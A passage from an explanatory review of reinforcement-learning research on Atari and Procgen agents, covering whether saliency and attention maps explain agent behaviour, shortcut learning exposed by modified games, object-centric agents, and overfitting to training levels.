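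Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, worked out the displacement for a single convolutional layer. Take a picture $W$ pixels wide and a filter $L$ pixels wide that moves $S$ pixels at a time. If a pixel lies $l$ pixels into the filter's window number $m$, counting from zero, then stretching the map to the size of the picture displaces it by

$$D = (mS + l) - \frac{mS + l\,S/L}{1 + (S-L)/W}$$

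The first part is the pixel's true position and the second is where the map puts it. With a picture 84 pixels wide, a filter 8 pixels wide and steps of 4 pixels, the error ranges from 3.8 pixels in one direction to 3.3 in the other. If the filter moves by its own width ($S = L$), the windows don't overlap and the error is zero. When windows do overlap, several positions can respond to one object, which may then show up as several bright spots.

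Their agent therefore begins with non-overlapping convolutions. It computes a single attention map from their output, multiplies the content at each position by its attention weight, and then applies ordinary overlapping convolutions, which learn more efficiently. The researchers trained it on all 57 games for 50 million frames each.

The change seems to have done little harm to the agent's play. Across the 57 games, the paper lists a median of 944% and a mean of 157% for the new design, though the two labels may be swapped, since a few huge scores usually pull the mean on Atari well above the median. An agent with ordinary convolutions and the same attention got 955% and 146%, and one with non-overlapping convolutions alone got 896% and 134%. On six games, the new agent had a median of 1,550%, compared with 1,513% for the agent of Mott and colleagues.

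The new maps look sharper. In Space Invaders, one of the older agent's maps placed the enemies too far up and to the left, and another placed them too far down and to the left, while the new map covered them. But Pham and Cangelosi judged this by eye. They did not measure the remaining error or move the highlighted objects to see whether the agent's actions changed. Their design makes it clearer which pixels a bright spot refers to, but even when the weights are correctly placed, pixels with a weight of 0.9 can still affect the agent's action less than pixels with a weight of 0.1.

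### Testing the explanations

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers use these maps. Its survey of 90 papers found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, in 11 of the papers, that were based on saliency or attention maps. In 40 of the 46, the researchers used the map to explain what the agent was doing. Only three claims came with further evidence. For one of these, the researchers suspected that a Ms Pacman agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it. The agent went past without eating the pellet.

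By this count, none of the nine claims based on attention maps had been tested, including the one about trip wires. Some claims could hardly be tested. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that their Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show this to be false.

They proposed that researchers state each claim in three parts: which object is salient, what the agent has learned about it, and what behaviour results. They then tested three such claims on agents they had trained on Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They used Toybox, a rewritten version of the games that lets an experimenter move a brick or an enemy and then redraws the frame. The new frame looks normal, unlike a blurred one. For each claim, they drew three kinds of map: blur maps, maps of how fast the output changes with each pixel (integrated gradients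 belongs to the same family), and maps made by painting over whole objects.

Atrey and colleagues tested the claim that the Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels through the bricks, which was based on the tunnel's high saliency. If the claim were true, a tunnel somewhere else should be salient too. When they shifted the wall sideways, the saliency on the tunnel became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore it. The agent may well have learned to dig at one particular place, but the map was not evidence that it had learned a general idea of tunnels.

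Another claim was that the agent playing Amidar might use the displayed score as a guide to where it was on its route, since the score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, and the size of the drop depended on the change, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same throughout. With the object maps, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. So the map correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, but no one could use it to predict which changes would do the most harm.

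The last claim was that the Amidar agent avoided enemies by noticing the near ones, which had seemed more salient to people watching the maps. Across 1,000 frames, this pattern was weak or absent. In the blur maps, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies were in the expected direction, between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13.

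None of the three claims held up as stated. Atrey and colleagues chose them for being unusual, interesting or popular, and tested them in two games on one type of agent, which had no attention layer, so the result can't be taken as a failure rate for the 46 published claims. It does support their advice to use saliency maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them. The trip wires would be easy to test by moving some bullets across the bright spots and others past them at the same distance from the ship.

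### The dispute over attention in language models

Researchers who work on text had the same argument about attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that read a text word by word and then used attention to combine the results. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

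Neither was generally true. On film reviews, the rankings of words by weight and by gradient had a correlation of about 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In one negative review, the network put most of its weight on "waste". Jain and Wallace found quite different weights that favoured "was" and gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights often changed the prediction little.

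In simpler networks that process each word separately, the correlation on film reviews was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the reading step causes the problem, because it mixes information from the whole text into the representation of each word. The weight on "waste" then partly reflects the words around it. The convolutional layers in an Atari agent similarly mix information from neighbouring pixels.

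Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text and put them into a trained network that would never have computed them. A second explanation also does not make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that some of the tasks were poor tests because attention was barely needed. On one set of news articles, a network with equal attention weights scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights.

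They then trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. This worked, though the weights could not differ as much as in the original search. They also used the weights in a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. It scored 0.905 on film reviews with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and only 0.700 with the alternative weights. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words matter.

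Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a network's output depends on whether people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one, meaning one that reflects how the network reached that output. *A Survey On Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* describes a comparison in which Atari agents' saliency maps became more similar to the attention of expert players as the agents trained. That makes the maps more plausible, but an agent could look in the same places as an expert for different reasons.

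Later work has not settled the matter. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that anyone who wants to know which inputs mattered should use saliency methods instead of attention, because saliency methods are designed for that purpose. The Atari experiments suggest that this is only a partial solution, since people can misread saliency maps too. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) looked only at tasks where attention weights agreed with importance measures, and asked whether the maps improved people's trust in and reliance on the model. They found that attention did not work as an explanation even on those tasks. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, predicted that the debate would not end soon.

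### An agent that keeps only ten patches

Jain and Wallace saw more promise in "hard" attention, which selects a few inputs and discards the rest. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) uses hard attention in a very small agent. The agent cuts a frame of 96 by 96 pixels into 529 overlapping patches, each 7 pixels wide. Each patch divides one vote among all the patches by comparing keys and queries, as in the larger agent. The agent keeps the ten patches with the most votes.

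The agent then discards the contents of the ten selected patches and passes only the positions of their centres, 20 numbers in all, to an LSTM with 16 units, which chooses the action. The whole agent has 3,667 adjustable numbers, about a hundredth of the CoinRun network's total. Ordinary gradient training cannot handle the abrupt cutoff in selecting the top ten, so Tang and colleagues used an evolutionary method. Like the random search for walking robots, it tries many variants of the weights and needs only their total rewards.

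Here a map of the ten chosen patches shows everything that the LSTM receives from the current frame. It doesn't show why those patches were chosen, since all 529 patches contribute to the ranking, or how the LSTM uses their positions. In a shooting game called DoomTakeCover, for instance, the agent chose some patches on the status panel at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspected that the agent used them as fixed points for judging its distance from fireballs, but they did not test this.

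The agent averaged 914 points in CarRacing, where the threshold for solving the task is 900, and 1,125 in DoomTakeCover, where it is 750. A successor, *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025), divides the image into segments instead of square patches and reached 910 in CarRacing.

Tang and colleagues then changed the scenes without retraining. For comparison, they tested a PPO-trained convolutional network and a "world model" agent, which acts on a compressed description of the frame that a separate network has learned to produce.

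| Scene | Ten-patch agent | PPO network | World model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, original | 914 | 865 | 901 |
| Changed colours | 866 | 505 | 655 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 615 | 166 |
| Red blob near the car | 898 | 855 | 446 |
| DoomTakeCover, original | 1,125 | not tested | 959 |
| Higher walls | 934 | not tested | 243 |
| Different floor | 1,120 | not tested | 218 |
| Text on the screen | 1,035 | not tested | 240 |

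The small agent did best in every row, although the PPO network also did well with the red blob. The world model agent probably did worse because it has to describe the whole picture, including walls and floors that don't matter for the task. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that these changes suited their method, because they didn't alter the important objects.

The agent failed under other changes. When a second lane was added beside the real one, the agent attended to the false lane, crossed over and drove there. When online videos replaced the grass, it stopped, with its attention on a cat. When random noise replaced the grass, its average score fell to −58. In these cases the map helped diagnose the failures, because it showed that the patches the agent attended to had moved away from the road.

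Tang and colleagues also trained an agent from scratch on the noisy version. It averaged 577 points, well short of solving the game but far better than −58. All ten of its patches were on the noise, which covered everything except the road, so the agent presumably used their positions to work out where not to drive. Someone who saw only the heat map would conclude that the agent was ignoring the road.

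## Atari agents tested on easier versions of their games

In Pong, one of the most studied games in reinforcement learning, two players move paddles up and down to bounce a ball past each other, and the first to 21 points wins. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reported that agents can learn a shortcut in this game. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can position its own paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the height of the ball.

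Saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so a person looking at them would assume that the agent tracks the ball. The shortcut showed up when researchers tested a "lazy enemy" version of the game, in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it. This should make the opponent easier to beat, but in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, an agent trained with PPO went from winning by 18 points on average to losing by 15.

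The lazy version is no harder to learn than the original. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on it from scratch, and they won by 18 points. Agents trained for just as long on the original game lost the lazy version by about 13 points.

### Changing a game through its memory

The source code of these games is not public, so the researchers could not rewrite the rules directly. HackAtari, their set of modified games, instead changes the console's memory while a game is running. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory, which store information such as positions, colours and speeds. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) had already worked out what many of the bytes do by tracking objects on the screen and looking for bytes that changed with them, and by altering bytes one at a time and watching the picture.

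Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, 21 and 50. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting cell 50 has no effect because the game replaces the value at the next step. To make the opponent lazy, HackAtari holds its paddle still while the ball travels towards the agent. HackAtari detects the ball's direction by comparing its position from one step to the next, and during this time it keeps resetting the paddle to the height at which it hit the ball.

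Other variations are just as simple. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. In Space Invaders, variations shift the shields that protect the player's cannon one or three pixels to the right. Many people would not notice a shift of one pixel. The shift is even smaller in the agent's input, which is 84 pixels wide, while the original picture is 160.

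### Seventeen games and some volunteers

The 2025 study used one to four variations of each of its 17 games. The total is given as 30 in the text but 32 in a figure caption and the appendix. Six kinds of agent worked from pixels: DQN, three descendants of DQN, PPO and IMPALA, a method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. They trained on the original games for 200 million frames, which would take a person about 39 days of non-stop play. Each agent then played every version 30 times.

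Human volunteers played 15 of the games and one variation of each. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes in a recorded session, and then played the modified version for 15 minutes. The researchers report that 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, although another passage gives 134.

Scores in different games are not comparable, so the researchers measured the relative change after subtracting what random play earns:

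$$\text{change} = \frac{(S_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (S_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|S_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

Here $S$ is the player's score and $R$ is the score of random play, in the modified and original versions. Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. The PPO agent therefore scored 38.6 points more than random play in the original and 5.6 points more in the lazy version, a change of −85%.

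The table below gives average scores for seven variations, with the original game first. The averages leave out the best quarter and the worst quarter of each player's games.

| Variation | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
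| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

All six kinds of pixel agent did worse on average in the modified games. The size of the drop depended on both the agent and the change. When the shields in Space Invaders were shifted by one pixel, DQN lost more than two thirds of its score, while PPO scored slightly higher than in the original game.

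IMPALA did best. It lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people played, but its average across all the variations stayed above a reference score set by professional game testers. The ten losses include Bowling, where IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62. The formula counts this as a 57% drop because the score from random play rose more, from 63 to 90.

It is unclear why IMPALA did better. The researchers credit the way it collects data and updates the network. They also suggest that a network's architecture matters more than the training algorithm, and IMPALA's network is more complex than DQN's. However, they describe the PPO agent's network once as the standard one and once as IMPALA's type. If the second description is right, PPO's poor results are evidence against the architecture explanation.

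### How good is the human comparison?

The volunteers' scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and by 37% on Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired, or that they had learned a safe route that did not work in the new maze. The second explanation would mean that people overfit too, though PPO's score fell by 98% on the same change.

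The comparison shows how well each player's skill carried over, but little about who was better at the game. The volunteers' scores could rise even when they played badly. They lost at Pong in both versions. In Boxing they went from −2.8 to −0.9, an improvement of about 50%, although random play scores above zero in both versions. In Space Invaders, PPO still scored four times as much as they did after the shields had moved.

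Another weakness is that every volunteer played the modified version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. That could easily account for the small rise in Space Invaders, but it seems a poor explanation for Kangaroo, where scores rose fivefold, or Freeway, where they doubled. In Asterix the volunteers' scores rose fifteenfold, but random play also earned nine times as much as before, so points must have been easier to get.

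Despite these problems, I doubt a better-run study would reverse the main result. Crossing the road in Freeway is clearly easier when the traffic is stopped, even without volunteers to confirm it, yet DQN scored zero in that version.

### Giving agents objects instead of pixels

If pixels are the problem, one remedy is to give the agent a list of objects instead. The 2024 paper that reported the Pong shortcut did this with agents called SCoBots, whose lists include each object's position, size and colour. Fixed formulas then compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between the player's paddle and the ball. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert the trained network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

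People can read the tree and remove relations from its inputs. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues corrected the problem by removing the distance between the player's paddle and the opponent's, so that the agent had to rely on the ball.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) proposed a lighter method, OCCAM, which keeps the picture but blanks out everything except the objects. In one version the objects keep their appearance, in another each object becomes a plain white rectangle, and in a third each type of object gets a separate picture, or plane.

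The 2025 study compared several of these designs. All the agents below trained with PPO, but those with rectangles and planes trained for only 40 million frames.

| Variation | White rectangles | Planes | Object list | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red player | 96 → 96 | 97 → 96 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 259 → 256 | 371 → 390 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | 19 → 12 | 19 → 17 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |
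| Freeway, stopped cars | 33 → 0 | 33 → 19 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,227 → 548 | 6,211 → 294 | 4,583 → 210 | 3,620 → 90 |

Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, whereas the ordinary PPO agent dropped from 99 to −1 in Boxing when its boxer turned red. This is true by design for the white rectangles, because they contain no colour. The OCAtari software can supply an agent's objects by reading them from the console's memory, which no camera-based system could do. On six or seven games in 2023, OCAtari scored 94% on a combined measure that penalises missed and false detections, while two neural networks that had learned to find objects scored 31% and 77%.

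But in lazy Pong, which changes the gameplay, the agent with an object list did even worse than the pixel agent. This shows that having the ball's position does not stop an agent from relying on the opponent's paddle. Blüml and colleagues think the masked pictures helped because they preserve which objects are close together. The ball touches the agent's paddle, unlike the opponent's paddle, so a convolutional network that processes small patches may learn to use the ball more easily. They take the success of the masked pictures as evidence that agents can avoid Pong's shortcut without lists of objects and relations.

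SCoBots' average score fell the least on the easier versions, by 0.2 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a professional tester's score. IMPALA's fell by 0.5 and the other pixel agents' by 1.0 to 1.4. But SCoBots also started from lower scores. They scored 116 in the original Amidar, where PPO scored 1,052, and zero in both versions of Kangaroo.

The case for giving agents objects has held up reasonably well since, at least for changes in appearance. A follow-up by Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026), *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, found that object planes made agents substantially more robust, and that adding them to ordinary pixels also helped. *SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2026), from a different group, started from the same problem with pixels and also gave its agents objects.

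### Does failing an easier game show a shortcut?

The 2025 study concludes that deep reinforcement learning agents consistently rely on shortcuts. It argues that an agent that had learned the right thing might fail at a harder version of its game but should not fail at an easier one. I think this argument works well for Pong and less well for several of the other games.

Kangaroo is the clearest problem case. The player is a mother kangaroo who climbs to rescue her joey and earns points for punching monkeys. With the monkeys and coconuts removed, she can walk to the joey in safety, yet PPO agents trained on the original game scored zero. In their 2024 experiments, Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO agents on the safe version from the start, and these scored zero too. The safe version is easier for a person but was harder to learn by trial and error, because without monkeys to punch,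 an agent that begins by acting at random seldom earns any points to learn from.

The trained agent's failure still shows that it could score 13,525 without learning to reach the joey. That has more to do with what the game rewarded than with a misleading cue. Similarly, most of an agent's points in Seaquest come from shooting enemies, and one variation removes all the enemies.

In Breakout, PPO's score collapsed when the ball and paddle turned red, but rose slightly, from 391 to 413, when the bricks turned red instead. The agent had probably learned to recognise the ball and paddle by their brightness, since its input is grayscale. The ball is what a Breakout agent should watch, so if we called its brightness a shortcut, almost any failure on an unfamiliar picture would count as one, and the term would explain very little.

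Networks can be sensitive to much smaller differences. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games from scratch. They say that agents cannot simply move between the originals and such copies because the implementations differ slightly. So an agent that fails in a near-perfect copy of its game has not necessarily learned the wrong strategy.

Even lazy Pong shows the agent unfamiliar images, such as the opponent waiting at the bottom while the ball flies past at the top. The evidence for a shortcut is still good there, because the researchers predicted which change would cause trouble, and removing the opponent from a SCoBot's inputs fixed the problem. A more direct test for pixel agents would be to keep the ball where it is, move only the opponent's paddle, and see whether the agent's paddle follows.

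People also come to these games with knowledge the agents lack. The volunteers knew what a road was before they played Freeway, and had read a page explaining the game's aim, scoring and controls. The agents had to learn everything from pixels and rewards. In *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson (2020) had already suggested that people and these agents learn different kinds of knowledge when they master an Atari game.

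In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o, a language model that can process images, relied on prior knowledge to play seven difficult Atari games without any training on them. It often worked out the goal from the screen, and in Freeway, Gravitar and Solaris it matched or beat agents that had trained for hundreds of thousands of steps. But it was clumsy at carrying out its plans. Understanding a game is evidently a different ability from playing it well, and the trained Atari agents mostly have the second.

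The researchers would accept much of this. They argue that agents need more of the assumptions people bring to a task, including a model of how objects move and affect each other. A footnote also narrows the claim in their title by defining "intelligence" as the ability to adapt to simplified versions of a task.

Some newer agents do learn a model of the game, which predicts what will happen next, and practise inside it. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five such agents by letting the same external policy play inside each of their models. In one model the ball disappeared, in another the player's paddle disappeared, and in a third the ball reversed direction for no reason. These errors show that an agent can be strong at Pong even though its model of the game is poor, but it is hard to know how typical they are because each agent had only one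 training run.

The JAXtari researchers, some of whom also worked on the 2025 study, trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and again found that scores fell under most modifications, including simplifications and visual changes that left the rules alone. They now interpret these drops more cautiously. They write that some modifications may change a game's objective, difficulty or best strategy, so they recommend reporting changes to visuals, rules and rewards separately.

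Their software should also make it easier to find out why an agent failed. A PPO agent can train on 100 million steps of a rebuilt game in about half an hour on one graphics processor. Researchers could therefore train a second agent on every modified version, as was done for Pong and Kangaroo, to check whether that version can be learned at all before attributing the failure to the first agent.

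## CoinRun: how many training levels an agent needs

The modified Atari games changed what the agents saw or what they had to do, so a fall in score could have several causes. CoinRun, the platform game with procedurally generated levels, allows a cleaner test because the test levels differ from the training levels only in being new to the agent. Cobbe and colleagues designed the game to find out how many levels an agent must train on before it can play new ones.

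The character starts at the far left of the level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The only reward is a fixed one for getting the coin. A level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 steps. An ideal player needs 50 to 500 steps. The generator also picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the level's size and how often obstacles appear. The coin is at the far right in the test levels too, so the test results don't show whether an agent is heading for the coin or just heading right.

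### Scores on old and new levels

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents with PPO for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of levels, ranging in size from 100 to 16,000, and the ninth got a new level for each game. A game lasts about 100 steps on average, so the ninth agent saw roughly two million levels, while the agent with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets and scored each agent on 10,000 games.

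They did all this with two networks, a small one with three convolutional layers from earlier work on Atari and a deeper one from the IMPALA agent. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, with the gap in percentage points.

| Training levels | Small: training | Small: new | Gap | IMPALA: training | IMPALA: new | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.7 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.8 |
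| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.3 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 23.2 | 97.71 | 84.84 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 17.1 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.8 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.94 | 84.02 | 4.9 | 98.13 | 97.29 | 0.8 |
| 12,000 | 89.11 | 86.41 | 2.7 | 98.14 | 97.51 | 0.6 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.7 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.8 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.2 |

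The gap between the small network's training and test scores shrank by 31 points as the number of training levels rose from 100 to 16,000. About a third of that came from its training score falling from 99% to 89%. Even with unlimited training levels, the network solved only about 90% of levels, so overfitting was no longer its main problem.

When both networks were trained on 100 levels, the IMPALA network did no better on new levels than the small one, but IMPALA trained on 2,000 levels did slightly better than the small network trained on unlimited levels. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on the network as well as the game. A larger version of IMPALA did better than the original when trained on 500 levels, though further increases in size helped less.

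### Mazes and scattered coins

In RandomMazes, the agent looks for a goal in a maze between 3 and 25 cells wide and sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it. It has to remember where it has been, so Cobbe and colleagues added an LSTM to the IMPALA network. With 16,000 training mazes, the agent solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones, a gap of nearly 12 points, compared with 0.3 in CoinRun. The gap was still sizeable with 20,000 mazes and fell below one point only at 64,000. The CoinRun agents had no LSTM, so it is hard to say how much of the larger gap comes from the mazes and how much from the LSTM.

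A harder version of CoinRun scatters several coins over a larger level. Agents trained on 100 of these levels averaged 14.0 points on them and 2.2 on new ones. The training score fell to 10.4 with 1,600 levels and then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. This rise is unusual, because training scores in most of machine learning get worse as the training set grows. Cobbe and colleagues think that a large set of levels acts as a curriculum, because skills the agent learns on some training levels help it on others.

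### What the standard remedies did

Researchers who train networks to label photographs have several ways to reduce overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues tried them on IMPALA agents with 500 CoinRun levels:

- A weight penalty (L2 regularisation) adds the sum of the squared weights, times a small constant, to the quantity that training minimises. This discourages large weights. It noticeably reduced the gap.
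- Dropout sets a random share of the network's units to zero during training, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. It also reduced the gap, but by less, and training took longer. The best share was 10%.
- Altered images had rectangles of random size and colour pasted over them. This improved scores on new levels.
- Batch normalisation rescales each layer's outputs by their average and spread in the current batch of training data. It gave a significant boost as well.
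- Added randomness came in two forms. Either the program sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one, or it paid a larger bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out. Each helped more than any of the other remedies.

The comparison is a little uneven, because the runs with added randomness lasted 512 million steps and those with the weight penalty lasted 256 million. But randomness could plausibly work well because it pushes the agent into parts of each level that its own policy would never visit.

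Combining altered images, batch normalisation and the weight penalty worked only slightly better than using one of them alone, so they may all address much the same problem. Added randomness combined poorly with the other methods, and the researchers could not identify why.

### Agents that memorise

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) tested how much an agent can memorize. The agents moved around small mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding those with negative ones. The best possible score was 2.1 in every maze. In the simplest type of maze, the best agents scored 2.1 on their training mazes whether they trained on 10 or 10,000. On new mazes, however, they scored −0.1 with 10 training mazes, 1.2 with 100, 2.0 with 1,000 and 2.1 with 10,000.

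The researchers then randomly reversed the rewards of about half the objects in each training maze, and kept those reversals whenever the maze came up again. Because the same object could earn points in one maze and lose them in another, an agent could do well only by recognising the maze and remembering which objects were good in it. The agents still scored 2.1 on 100 of these training mazes, 2.0 on 1,000 and 1.2 on 10,000, but they scored below zero on new mazes.

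Many Atari researchers had tried to prevent memorisation by adding randomness to the game. One method, sticky actions, repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, regardless of its new choice. Another starts the agent in a random place. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained under these conditions could still memorise scrambled mazes. Overfitted agents also kept scoring well in the mazes they knew when the same randomness was added only at test time, so the overfitting showed up only when they were tested in separate mazes.

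This is compatible with the CoinRun result. Random starts raised scores on new mazes slightly, so randomness can reduce overfitting without preventing it.

The scrambled mazes also help explain why a larger network did better in CoinRun, even though its extra weights should have made memorising easier. Zhang and colleagues compared their usual convolutional network with a bigger one. The bigger network memorised more, scoring 1.6 in training on 10,000 scrambled mazes, against 1.2 for the usual one. But it also did better on new mazes after both had trained on 100 ordinary ones, scoring 1.4 against 1.2. A network without convolutions scored only 0.9 on the new mazes. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere, which suits ordinary mazes because an object in them is worth the same wherever it lies. Whether a network learns a general rule seems to depend more on how well its design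 fits the task than on how much it could memorise.

### Sixteen games

Results from two or three games are weak evidence for general claims. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. All of them use the same 64 by 64 pixel image size and 15 actions. Agents usually train on 200 levels at the easy setting and 500 at the hard setting.

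The researchers also trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, the agents overfitted to small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and new ones. Widening the IMPALA network improved scores on new levels, while the small Atari network learned almost nothing. In a few games, the gap was small only because the agents played badly on all levels.

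In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues imitated the way agents train on Atari. The agent always began at the same first level and moved through the rest in a fixed order, advancing only when it succeeded. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels and appeared to be making progress. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. A high score on a fixed sequence of situations, which is what most Atari results report, is therefore weak evidence of skill.

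### Why an agent should sometimes hedge

The remedies so far are all meant to make the network's choices more accurate on new levels. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent also needs a strategy for when its first choice may be wrong.

Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. It learns to read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos, it may read fewer than 95% of the maps correctly. It would then do better to look through the windows, but nothing in its training rewards that choice.

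A finite set of training levels, which we can call $\mathcal{D}$, leaves many possibilities open about how unseen levels work. Ghosh and colleagues treat each possibility as a separate environment $\mathcal{M}$ with a probability given the evidence. If the agent's initial assumptions are sound, the expected return of a policy $\pi$ on new levels is its average over all of them:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right]$$

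The agent doesn't know which of these environments it is in. So even when the screen contains all the information needed, the agent is like a player who can't see part of the board. Its best policy may include actions, such as looking through windows, that are not the best in any one of the possible environments.

Suppose a reward lies behind one of three doors and, given its training, the agent should assign the doors probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that always tries the first door succeeds half the time and otherwise keeps opening the wrong door. An agent that tries each door in turn always succeeds within three attempts and needs 1.7 on average, but it must remember which doors it has tried. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy without memory in such a guessing game is to choose each option with a probability proportional to the square root of the belief in it. The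 agent would then choose the three doors with probabilities of 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, and need 2.9 attempts on average. Choosing doors completely at random takes an average of 3.

They tested the idea with pictures of clothing. The agent had to name the item, and lost a point for each wrong answer until it got the right one. In training it learned the right answer for every picture, so it never needed a second guess. On a new picture it either got the answer at once or repeated the same wrong answer until the end. Two altered versions of the agent scored the same as the original in training but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other went down its list of answers in order.

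This is another reason why added randomness helps, and also why it is a crude remedy. Ideally, an agent would act decisively in mazes like those it knows and try different actions in unfamiliar ones. A general bonus for randomness doesn't depend on how unsure the agent should be, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that it can fail badly.

Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives an action a significant probability if any of the four does. LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and tied in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of its random initial policy, a decline that LEEP avoided.

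These results support hedging more than gathering information, because LEEP's policies have no memory and can't rule out options they have already tried. Adding memory can also cause overfitting, as it did in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) for agents trained for reward in two Procgen games with 200 levels. Trying things out also works only when the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which builds on the same theory, notes that exploring at test time has a downside. In CoinRun, a wrong jump into an obstacle ends the level, so the agent can't try something else.

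### Better than chance?

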